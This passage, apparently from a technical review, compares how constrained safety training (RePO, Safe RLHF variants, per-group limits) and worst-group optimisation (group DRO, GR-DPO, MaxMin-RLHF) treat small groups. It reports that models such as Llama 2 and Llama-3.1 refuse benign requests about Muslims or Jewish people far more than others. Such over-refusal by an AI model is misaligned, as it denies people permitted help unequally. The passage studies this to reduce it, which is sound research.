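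| Chinese people | Llama 2 often refused Chinese surnames (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Poorly protected (Brito and colleagues), but among the best-protected nationalities on GPT-4o (Khorramrouz and Levy) |
| Jewish people | Refused most on Llama-3.1-8B (Hasan and Biswas), but Llama 2 refused Jewish names less often than most other groups' names (Chehbouni and colleagues) | Close to average (Brito and colleagues), but poorly protected on Llama-3.1-8B (Hasan and Biswas) |

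Some of these differences come from how the models were tested. A name may not trigger the same reaction as an identity word, and a model may refuse a plain request but answer a disguised one. The studies also tested different models, so the table cannot show how any one model treats all four groups.

Two kinds of error could produce these patterns. If a model is too sensitive to any mention of a group, it will refuse more requests about that group, both harmless and harmful. The results for Muslims are consistent with this. If a model is poor at telling harmful requests about a group from harmless ones, it can refuse more of the harmless requests and also answer more of the harmful ones.

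Llama-3.1-8B may have the second problem with prompts about Jewish people. It refused benign prompts about them more often than those about any other group, and it gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the toxic ones, the second-highest rate among the 13 groups. The rate for Muslims was 0.04%. The evidence on protection is weak because these rates represent only about 19 and 4 harmful answers. The second judge that Hasan and Biswas used labeled about ten times as many of this model's answers harmful overall, so the ranking of groups could change with the judge.

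An auditor should test both harmless and harmful requests about the same groups on the same model. A model can refuse many harmless requests about a group without protecting it well, and it can have a high defence rate and still serve the group poorly.

### Why audits cannot identify the cause

Developers publish little about the data and methods behind their safety training. Khorramrouz and Levy say they did not investigate the source of the bias, and Chehbouni and colleagues list the lack of published training data as a limitation. An unequal refusal rate is therefore not evidence that a developer used an average safety constraint, or that such a constraint caused the inequality.

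Similar gaps can arise without a constraint on average safety. Meta instead trained Llama 2 with a rule that switched between safety and helpfulness scores, and the resulting models refused requests involving Muslim names far more often than those involving White names.

Hasan and Biswas suggest that post-training shapes refusals more than architecture does, because models from the same family behave alike. Three generations of Qwen refused similar shares of ToxiGen's benign prompts, between 2.67% and 3.32%. But Llama's rates varied more, at 6.62% for Llama-2-7B, 17.08% for Llama-3-8B and 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. The differences between the two families were also not statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence for this explanation.

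Several other causes could produce the same gaps, and a developer with access to the training process could test each of them:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few safety examples about the group | Retrain a copy with more of them, keeping the total amount of data the same | The gap shrinks |
| Errors in the reward or cost scores | Score an answer and a refusal to matched prompts about each group | Equally safe answers get worse scores for one group |
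| A separate safety filter | Run the model without the filter | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| Associations learned before safety training | Test the earlier version of the model | The same stereotypes already appear |
| An average safety constraint | Add harmful prompts about other groups, once with λ fixed and once with λ free to change | The group's refusals rise more when λ can change |

In the last test, the added harmful prompts raise the average cost and therefore λ. A group whose harmless answers have inflated cost scores would then get more refusals, even though its own prompts had not changed. If λ were held fixed, any remaining effect would have to come from the added data.

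The causes can also combine. In the earlier two-group example, the refusals required both a wrong cost score and a λ high enough for that error to change the model's behavior.

Audits rule out some of these causes for particular models. Hasan and Biswas ran the open models on their own hardware, so a filter on a company's servers cannot explain their results. When Khorramrouz and Levy switched Gemini's adjustable filter from blocking only high-risk content to blocking nothing, the mix of refusals and answers barely changed. This filter is therefore an unlikely cause, but Google may use other safeguards that users cannot turn off.

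The evidence is mixed on whether data coverage is the cause, as Hasan and Biswas suspect. The gains from targeted training show that new examples can change a model's behaviour. But Native Americans gained protection without any examples about them, so the number of examples about each group would not be enough to predict which groups a model protects.

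## Limits on single prompts, on the worst cases and on each group

Developers can replace the average safety constraint with limits that let safe responses offset dangerous ones less, or not at all. These limits can make protection more even, but each depends on a measure of harm. If a group's harmless prompts look dangerous by that measure, the model can refuse that group more often.

### Counting only the harmful responses

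The strictest replacement requires every response to be safe:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response

Du and colleagues note that this limit is hard to enforce with a neural network because it applies to every possible response. A language model gives almost any text some probability, however small, so it cannot meet the limit exactly.

Peng and colleagues turn the limit into a penalty. They replace each cost with max{c, 0}, which keeps the costs of harmful responses and sets all others to zero. The average of these numbers is zero only if no response is harmful, so holding it at zero is equivalent to limiting every response. Training then maximises

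E[r(x, y) − λ · max{c(x, y), 0}] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Their algorithm, rectified policy optimization (RePO), repeats four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. The algorithm separates answers with a cost of zero or less from those with a positive cost.
3. For the safe answers, the update increases reward alone. For the unsafe ones, it increases (reward − λ · cost) / (1 + λ).
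4. λ rises by a step size times the batch average of max{c, 0}, up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike in Safe RLHF, λ never falls, because that average cannot be negative. The fixed maximum (15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B) stops λ from growing without limit. It also removes the guarantee, since a high enough reward for a harmful answer can outweigh the penalty.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a DPO-based method that also limits the average.

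| Starting model | Training | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4o) | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
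| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

RePO gave more safe answers than any other method on both models, according to both judges. The evidence on helpfulness is weaker, because the reward model used to score it was also used in training, and GPT-4o was instructed to prioritise harmlessness in its comparisons. The Llama runs used different learning rates for RePO and Safe RLHF, so the change in penalty may not explain the whole difference between them.

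The test prompts came from collections designed to test for harm. The results show that RePO reduced dangerous answers, but they don't show how often models trained with it refused harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

Such refusals would increase in the two-group example, where the cost model gives harmless answers a cost of 0.2 for group A and 1.0 for group B. A cut-off of zero would penalise answers for both groups. If the developer instead penalises only costs above 0.5, the model answers 98% of A's prompts, as it would without any constraint, but almost none of B's once λ is high. Overall it answers 93% of prompts, more than the 87% under the average constraint, although B is worse off.

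### Penalising the average or each response

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also uses a cut-off at zero, but applies it after averaging. With d as the limit, the two penalties are:

- *Certifiable Safe RLHF*: λ · max{E[c(x, y)] − d, 0}
- RePO: λ · E[max{c(x, y), 0}]

The earlier pair of responses had costs of −10 and +5. With a limit of zero, the first penalty is zero because their average cost is negative. The second is 2.5λ because the safe response cannot cancel the harmful one.

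The first penalty therefore still allows safety compensation. While the average is below the limit, training does nothing to discourage dangerous answers, including those a small group receives. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its method enforces safety only in expectation, and argues that enforcing it on each response would make training brittle.

Its advantage is that λ can stay fixed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. The best model that meets the limit incurs no penalty. Breaking the limit can add at most R to the reward, so a model that breaks it can do as well overall only if its penalty, λ times the excess cost, is at most R. The excess is therefore at most R/λ. The paper's theorem also allows rewards between −R and R, where λ must be twice as large to guarantee the same bound.

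In the two-group example, any fixed λ above 2.01 gives the same result as Safe RLHF. The fixed penalty makes training simpler but doesn't change how the model treats the groups.

Human judges compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred the new model 677 times to 455 for harmlessness and 602 times to 503 for helpfulness. The researchers had also replaced the cost model, so the comparison does not show how much the new penalty contributed.

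For a group that receives dangerous answers, a penalty on each response, as in RePO, is better than a penalty on the average. It can be worse for a group with inflated cost scores, because it penalises every safe answer that the cost model wrongly scores as unsafe. A penalty on the average doesn't affect those answers as long as the average cost is low enough.

### Limiting how often failures occur, or how bad they are

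A chance constraint limits the share of examples that fail. Entesari and Fazlyab apply one when a developer fine-tunes a model that has already had safety training. They start with a fixed set of prompts and safe responses, and measure how much less likely each response becomes:

Δ = log π₀(y|x) − log π(y|x)

Here π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. A Δ of 0.1 means that the response has become about 10% less likely. The constraint is

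share of examples with Δ > τ ≤ α

A share changes in jumps, which gradient methods cannot follow, so training uses a smoother and stricter condition:

average of max{1 + s(Δ − τ), 0} ≤ α

In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, s is 10 and α is 0.05. With these values the expression simplifies to max{10Δ, 0}, so the average of max{Δ, 0} must not exceed 0.005. By Markov's inequality, at most 5% of the examples then have a Δ above 0.1. RePO applies the same cut-off at zero to a different measure of harm.

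At each step, the algorithm checks whether the ordinary fine-tuning update would move the model too quickly towards breaking the condition. If so, it makes the smallest change to the update that prevents this. The check roughly doubles the time per step.

The method kept the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level even when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. After training with the method on a sentiment task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 34.0% of test prompts, compared with 35.0% before training and 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on the task was 95.7%, compared with 97.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method reduced accuracy much more on a maths task, where the model scored only 26.7%, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

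The constraint is relative to the starting model, so it also preserves that model's weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the prompts before the sentiment training and 77.6% after it.

A chance constraint gives little protection to a group no larger than the share of failures it allows. If α is 5%, every example from a group that makes up 5% of the data can fail by any amount. The stricter training condition limits the size of those failures, but an entire group with 1% of the data could still have a Δ of 0.5. To ensure that no more than a tenth of a 5% group fails, a developer would have to set α to 0.5%.

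*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* limits how severe the worst responses are. It sorts the costs from lowest to highest and compares the trained model with the reference model at each point:

∫ w(q) · max{Q₀(q) − Q(q), 0} dq ≥ κ

Q(q) is the cost below which a share q of the trained model's responses fall, and Q₀(q) is the same for the reference model. The weight w(q) sets which part of the range matters. Putting all the weight on the highest costs targets the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst responses. The constraint guarantees that this average falls by at least κ if the trained model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at any point that carries weight.

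A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the CVaR weighting gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, but it had lower helpfulness scores and a higher average cost. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs.

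Focusing on the worst responses helps a small group if its dangerous answers are among them. But in the two-group example without a constraint, harmless answers to group B make up about 98% of the 5% of responses with the highest cost, so a limit on those responses would apply almost entirely to B.

### Meeting an average limit with stated confidence

To guard against lucky test results, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* splits the prompts into two sets. The developer trains on the first set under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

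average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ b

K grows with the required confidence and shrinks as the number of samples increases. The developer then tests the finished model on the m prompts in the second set, using the upper end of a confidence interval:

average cost + t · (standard deviation / √m) ≤ b

The value t comes from Student's t distribution. If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. The guarantee is

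P(E[c(x, y)] ≤ b) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the accepted risk of error. It holds if the sample average is roughly normally distributed and users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with δ set at 10%. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. In single runs with stricter limits of −9 and −12, the algorithm met both limits and Safe RLHF met neither.

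This guarantee still applies to an average. In the earlier example, 5% of responses scored +16 and the rest averaged −4. With 4,000 test prompts and δ at 10%, the upper bound on the average is about −2.9, so the model passes a limit of zero even if all the dangerous answers go to one group.

A developer could run the same test separately for each group, but small groups would need a large safety margin. Suppose there are 20 groups, and one supplies 40 of the 4,000 test prompts. To keep the total risk of error at 10%, the developer would allow 0.5% per group. If costs within the small group have a standard deviation of 4.4, the group's measured average cost would have to be about 1.9 points below the limit to pass.

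### A separate limit for each group

Instead of only testing each group, a developer can give each one its own limit during training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[c(x, y) | x in group g] ≤ b_g for every group g

Each group then has its own multiplier, which depends only on that group's average cost. The best policy keeps the form that Chittepu and colleagues derived for a single limit, with the group's multiplier replacing the common λ. If a prompt belongs to several groups, their multipliers add up. Safe answers outside a group can no longer offset dangerous answers within it, although answers within the group can still offset one another.

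*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training a language model with a separate multiplier for each constraint. Its constraints concern different objectives, but the same structure would work for groups.

*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) studies group limits outside language models. Each group must receive a minimum reward, which can differ between groups. Because traits overlap, the number of groups grows quickly, and ten yes-or-no traits already give 1,024 combinations. To avoid checking every combination, the method searches for the group whose limit the current policy violates most. In simulated networks, it kept average violations low for all groups.

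Sample size is also a problem in language-model training. In a batch of 128 prompts, the size that Peng and colleagues used, a group with 1% of the prompts would supply one or two. The group's multiplier would therefore be updated from very noisy estimates unless the developer averaged over many batches or sampled the group more often.

The table applies group limits to the two-group example.

| Constraint | B's share of prompts | A's prompts answered | B's prompts answered | All prompts answered |
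|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit of 0.175 | 5% | 92% | 2% | 87% |
| Limit of 0.175 for each group | 5% | 87.5% | 17.5% | 84% |
| Average limit of 0.2 | 1% | 97% | 80% | 97% |
| Limit of 0.2 for each group | 1% | 98% | 20% | 97% |

At a limit of 0.175, the group limits help B. B's multiplier falls from 2.01 to 1.39, and A's rises to 2.57. For every 1,000 prompts, B gains about 8 answers and A loses about 39, because each answer to B uses five times as much of the measured budget as an answer to A. B still gets far fewer answers than A because the wrong cost score determines how many fit within B's limit.

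At the looser limit of 0.2, group limits make B much worse off. Under the average limit, A's low costs offset B's inflated scores, so the model could answer 80% of B's prompts. A separate limit for B prevents this offsetting and cuts the figure to 20%. Offsetting can therefore protect a small group from errors in the cost model, although it can also hide dangerous answers to that group.

The developer could raise B's limit to 0.875, which would raise its answer rate to 87.5%. But this would also loosen the limit on any prompts from B that really are dangerous. The developer would also have to know that the scores are wrong, and in that case it would be better to correct them.

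### Limiting refusals directly

The methods above limit harm, so they are best suited to groups that get too little protection. To protect a group from over-refusal, a developer can limit refusals as well. Hounie and colleagues do this for individual training prompts. They keep the model close to a helpful reference model, subject to two conditions:

- P(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt
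- P(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt

Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model breaks that example's limit. The model may be unable to meet every limit at once, for instance because a label is wrong. An optional version of the method therefore relaxes individual limits, with a penalty that grows with the square of the relaxation.

A Llama model with 7 billion parameters refused all the unsafe test prompts after this training, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average constraints reduced the win rate by 9%. This suggests that limits on single examples can preserve more helpfulness than average constraints, at least on ordinary requests.

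The 1,000 safe training prompts were long, general instructions. The cap on refusals would directly protect a small group only if the developer added harmless prompts from that group. The cap also needs reliable labels, because a harmless prompt labelled unsafe would get a multiplier that pushes the model to refuse it.

None of these papers reports over-refusal or helpfulness for separate groups of users in its main results. Peng and colleagues break down GPT-4o's verdicts by test set, and the high-confidence method's results cover eight kinds of harm, such as crime and social bias. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports human verdicts on XSTest only as totals for the whole benchmark, with its model correctly answering 225 harmless prompts and the Safe RLHF model 221.

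Capping refusals for one group without correcting the cost model can shift refusals to other users. Suppose the developer in the two-group example keeps the average limit of 0.175 and also requires the model to answer at least 85% of B's prompts. Those answers have inflated scores, so they use up about a quarter of the limit. The model can then answer only 70% of A's prompts, down from 92%, although none of the answers to either group is harmful.

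## Training for the worst-off group

Capping one group's refusals can increase refusals for other users, and the developer has to decide in advance which group to protect and where to set the cap. With a worst-group objective, the developer still has to define the groups but doesn't have to make those two decisions. The model is trained to improve results for whichever group currently has the worst ones.

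The standard algorithm is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It minimises the largest loss of any group:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and L_g is the average loss on group g's examples. Group sizes do not appear in the formula, so a group with 1% of the data counts as much as any other once its loss is the largest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted the method to large neural networks. They tested it on photographs of birds, photographs of faces, and a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

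### A game between the model and the weights

Training directly on the maximum would use only one group's examples at a time. Group DRO instead gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to one, and solves

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

Minimizing the worst-off group's loss is the same as minimizing the highest weighted average of the group losses that any choice of weights can give. This is because a weighted average is never larger than its largest member, and equals it when the worst-off group has all the weight. The problem is also a game in which one player sets the weights to maximize the weighted loss and the other adjusts the model to minimize it.

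The weights change by multiplication:

q_g(new) = q_g · exp(η · L_g) / Σ q_h · exp(η · L_h)

η is a step size, and the sum in the denominator runs over all groups. Suppose groups A and B start with weights of 0.5 each, A's loss is 0.3, B's loss is 0.8 and η is 0.5. A's weight is multiplied by exp(0.15) = 1.16 and B's by exp(0.40) = 1.49, which gives 0.58 and 0.75. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.44 and 0.56. The model then takes a training step on 0.44 times A's loss plus 0.56 times B's.

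If the losses did not change for ten steps, B's weight would reach 92%. Normally B's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle when the two losses are equal. If B's loss can never fall as low as A's, B's weight keeps growing towards 100%.

### Worst-group training on preferences

Group robust direct preference optimization (GR-DPO), the method of Ramesh and colleagues, plays this game with the DPO loss. Each step works as follows:

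1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset of N comparisons. It belongs to group g, which has N_g of them.
2. Multiply its loss by N/N_g and use the result to raise the group's weight.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Take a DPO step on the comparison, multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

The factor N/N_g corrects for how rarely a small group's comparisons are sampled, so over many steps a group's weight depends on its average loss rather than its size. The factor also makes the weights of small groups noisy, because a single odd comparison from a group with 1% of the data counts 100 times.

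Ramesh and colleagues prove that the gap between the worst-group loss and its best possible value shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, so halving the gap takes four times as many steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which is true if a developer trains only the last layer of a language model, but not if they train the whole network.

GR-DPO also adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently. Ramesh and colleagues show that if the model could fit every group's prompts separately, ordinary training would already give the worst-off group its best result. GR-DPO's objective helps only when groups compete for something, such as the network's parameters or limited data. An average safety constraint adds another kind of competition because all groups share the same limit.

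In synthetic tests with two groups and 300 comparisons, averaged over 20 runs, GR-DPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary DPO. Ramesh and colleagues also tried fixed weights that offset differences in group size. These weights came closest to GR-DPO when the groups differed only in size. They had no effect when the groups were equally large but differed in their responses. Ramesh and colleagues report no significant advantage for GR-DPO when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

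A more realistic test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred response was the country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was a random other answer. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, with a squared-loss variant of their method. The squared loss is lowest at a fixed gap between the two responses, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

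Averaged over five runs, the worst-off country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with the ordinary version of the same training. The method gave the most weight to two countries on which the model was already weak before preference training. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which had two of the three largest datasets, so a method that favoured small groups would have missed them. The test counted only the most popular answer, so it does not show whether minorities within each country gained.

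### The MaxMin-RLHF policy loop

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, applies the same principle to reinforcement learning. It first learns a separate reward model for each annotator group, which avoids averaging their preferences. It then repeats three steps:

1. The current language model answers a set of prompts, and each group's reward model scores the answers.
2. The algorithm picks the group with the lowest average reward.
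3. A reinforcement learning update raises that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

GR-DPO shifts weight between groups gradually, whereas this loop gives all the weight to one group at each update. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the starting model, judging by each simulated group's preferences. The pooled models learned from a single reward model.

| Pair of groups | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 mix | Pooled, 10:1 mix |
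|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First | Minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | Majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | Minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | Majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third | Minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The headline comparison, 60.0% against 45.1% for the first minority, probably overstates what the new objective achieves. Chakraborty and colleagues describe training the separate reward models on equal numbers of users from each group, so the 1:1 pooled model is the fairer baseline. Compared with that model, the minorities gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points.

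Each figure is also based on only 50 prompts, so a difference between two models has a margin of error of up to about 20 points. The direction of the differences is more convincing than their size, because in all three pairs both the majority and the minority did better than under the 1:1 pooled model.

### When the worst group keeps changing

In 2026, researchers applied the method to larger models and other kinds of training. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematical problems grouped by difficulty. Their system tracks how often the model solves a problem in at least one of eight attempts and groups the problems by that rate. Problems move between groups as the model improves during training.

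In a small test on the MATH benchmark, the model's accuracy on the worst group at the first attempt was 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning. It rose to 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new version. In the main experiments, the share of problems solved within eight attempts also rose overall:

| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With reweighted difficulty groups |
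|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0% | 67.6% |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can overstate the performance of a method whose results fluctuate. The gains are still large and appear at all three sizes.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the worst group changes during training. The groups were sources of training data, such as code, multilingual text and science questions. The source with the worst smoothed result changed on average 41 times per 1,000 steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning. The rate varied between experiments, and in reinforcement learning it ranged from 0 to 32. A developer who identified the worst group only once, before training, could therefore soon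 be helping the wrong group.

It is expensive to check every source at every step. The method of Zang and colleagues, DUCB-OGD, draws each batch from a single source and observes only that source's loss. It chooses the source with the highest value of

recent average loss + uncertainty bonus

The bonus for a source shrinks as the method samples it and grows while it goes unsampled, so the method returns to a neglected source even if its last known loss was low. In a timing test, a step took 21.94 seconds, compared with 21.90 for uniform sampling.

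For convex losses, Zang and colleagues prove that the average gap from the best possible worst-source loss shrinks roughly as (K/T)^(1/4), with K sources and T steps. Halving it can take 16 times as many steps. They also prove that no method with the same limited information can do much better. The table gives the accuracy they measured:

| Training | Model | Worst source, uniform | Worst source, DUCB-OGD | Average, uniform | Average, DUCB-OGD |
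|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 28.5% | 39.4% | 37.9% |
| Supervised | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| DPO | Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8% | 77.4% | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Reinforcement, puzzles | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% | 21.8% | 29.0% | 28.7% |
| Reinforcement, common sense | GLM4-9B | 77.9% | 84.9% | 84.1% | 87.7% |

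The worst source improved in all six settings. For DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, Zang and colleagues repeated the comparison three times and found an average gain of 2.6 points, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. The smaller gains in supervised training are less certain.

These results are good evidence that the algorithms work in modern training, but weaker evidence about fairness between users, because none of the groups consists of people. A group of hard maths problems and a group of Thai speakers can both have the highest loss, but may require different methods to reduce it.

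### What happens to average performance

Attention to one group can take something from the others. Sagawa and colleagues measured the loss in their image and sentence tasks, stopping the training early for both methods:

| Task | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
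| Faces | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

The average fell by only 0.6 to 2.8 points, while the worst group gained 12 to 79 points. Some groups were very small. For example, only 56 of the 4,795 bird photographs showed a waterbird on land, so even a very large change for that group barely affects the average.

Zang and colleagues found that the average fell by up to 1.5 points in three settings and rose by up to 3.7 points in the other three. Panaganti and colleagues found overall gains, and Chakraborty and colleagues found gains for both groups.

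A likely reason is that these groups' interests did not always conflict. Training on hard problems can teach skills that also help with easier ones, and simulated users who want different things may accept the same well-written answer. But when groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, or share a fixed limit on measured harm, one group can gain only if another loses.

### Overfitting to small groups

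Group DRO depends on each group's training loss, which a large network can reduce to almost zero by memorising the examples. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks for a long time with standard settings, even the worst group reached at least 99% accuracy on the training examples, which left the algorithm almost nothing to correct. On new photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group was 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO.

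Two changes that prevent memorisation made group DRO work. The first, early stopping, produced the results in the table above. The second, a much stronger penalty on large parameter values (regularisation), raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on faces to 86.7%, with an average of 93.5%. Ordinary training with the same penalty reached only 37.8% on the worst group. On the sentence task, early stopping helped but the penalty did not.

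Memorisation harms small groups most. In one run on the bird photographs, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new examples than on training examples for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. If C is 1, this adds 0.14 to the loss of a group with 50 examples and 0.03 to the loss of a group with 950. The small group therefore keeps some extra weight even when its training loss is low.

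Zang and colleagues point out that language-model training often uses each example only once, so the loss on a new batch measures performance on unseen examples. This no longer holds if a developer repeats a small group's preference dataset many times. Ramesh and colleagues explain that preference datasets usually record each comparison once, which makes the preference look certain. DPO can then keep widening the gap between the probabilities of the two responses despite the KL penalty. A small group's loss could fall close to zero, reducing the group's weight in training, while its members still received poor answers to new prompts.

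### Groups that capture the weights

Training can sometimes help another group more than the one with the highest loss. Suppose members of group A agree on 95% of comparisons, while members of group B are evenly split on every pair. Even a perfect model of both groups would have a loss of 0.20 on A and 0.69 on B, because individual choices in B are unpredictable. B would look worst off at every step, and its weight would approach one. The model would then learn almost nothing more about A, without any benefit to B.

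Noise can have a similar effect. In the test on the MATH benchmark, the earlier form of group DRO concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the version of Panaganti and colleagues kept about 24 active. Their version smooths each group's loss over time and limits how far a high loss can raise the weight. It also mixes in a small equal share for every group:

q_b = (1 − γ) · ω_b / Σ ω_j + γ/B

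ω_b is the weight from the smoothed loss of group b, B is the number of groups, and γ is the equal share. With γ at 0.1 and ten groups, every group has a weight of at least 1%. In practice, the training code applies ω_b directly, up to a maximum, so the formula describes the intended balance better than the exact update.

Panaganti and colleagues also show that exponential weights based on current losses optimise a softened worst-group objective:

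(1/η) · log Σ exp(η · L_b)

This value is never more than (log B)/η above the largest loss. With the earlier losses of 0.3 and 0.8, B's weight is 62% when η is 1 and 99% when η is 10. A lower η protects more against capture but weights the groups more equally.

Another remedy is to compare each group's loss with the loss a model could achieve for that group. Zang and colleagues tested AutoMixAlign, a 2025 method that trains a specialist model for each source and measures how far the shared model falls short of it. In DPO, the better version of AutoMixAlign reached 80.3% on the worst source for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 79.3% for DUCB-OGD, and the two were almost equal on Llama-3.2-3B. The method requires an extra training run for every group.

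The same idea would apply to auditing safety training. If a model writes poor Thai even without safety training, Thai speakers could get the highest weight because of a problem that changing the safety training cannot fix. A developer could avoid this by measuring each group's loss relative to its loss under a version of the model without safety training, as the Safety Cost does.

### The price of separate reward models

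MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for each group, but a small group supplies little data to train one. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes. MaxMin-RLHF came close to serving both groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. With a smaller share, training was meant to help the minority but relied on an inaccurate estimate of its preferences.

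Their alternative learns one set of features from everyone's comparisons and only a few weights for each group. The bound on the estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset rather than the group's part of it. For a group with 1% of the data, the difference is a factor of about ten, leaving aside the constants. The table shows how well the trained language models scored on the minority's preferences:

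| Minority share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True preferences known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

In both tasks, shared features helped more when the minority supplied 10% or less of the data than when it supplied more. On the maths task, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15%, probably because a group with enough data no longer benefits from features shaped mostly by others. The separate models scored lower at 5% than at 1%, so the maths results also vary for reasons other than group size.

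Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons needed, and the part due to the worst-group objective grows as 1/Δ⁴. Δ is the gap between the worst-off group and the next one in how widely each group's ideal model would spread its answers. If that gap halves, that part of the bound rises 16-fold.

Reward models trained on comparisons between answers have no fixed zero point, so adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group has the lowest average reward. Mukherjee and colleagues rule this out by assuming a particular linear form for the rewards. In practice, a developer could give every reward model the same average score on the reference model's answers. The algorithm would then treat the group that has gained least since training began as the worst off, even if another group is still served less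 well.

### Levelling down

A developer can close a performance gap between groups without helping anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness measures encourage this. If a measure depends only on how performance is distributed, lowering the best result counts as much as raising the worst. They find that researchers rarely collect the evidence needed to justify making performance worse for some groups, and propose judging fairness by the harm people suffer instead.

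A worst-group objective is less open to this criticism than a limit on the gap between groups, because it doesn't reward making the better-off group worse. But it doesn't reward keeping that group's performance high either. Suppose a model can answer at most 40% of group B's prompts well. The objective then has the same value whether the model answers 95% of group A's prompts well or only 40%. If training also gives B nearly all the weight, little prevents A's performance from declining.

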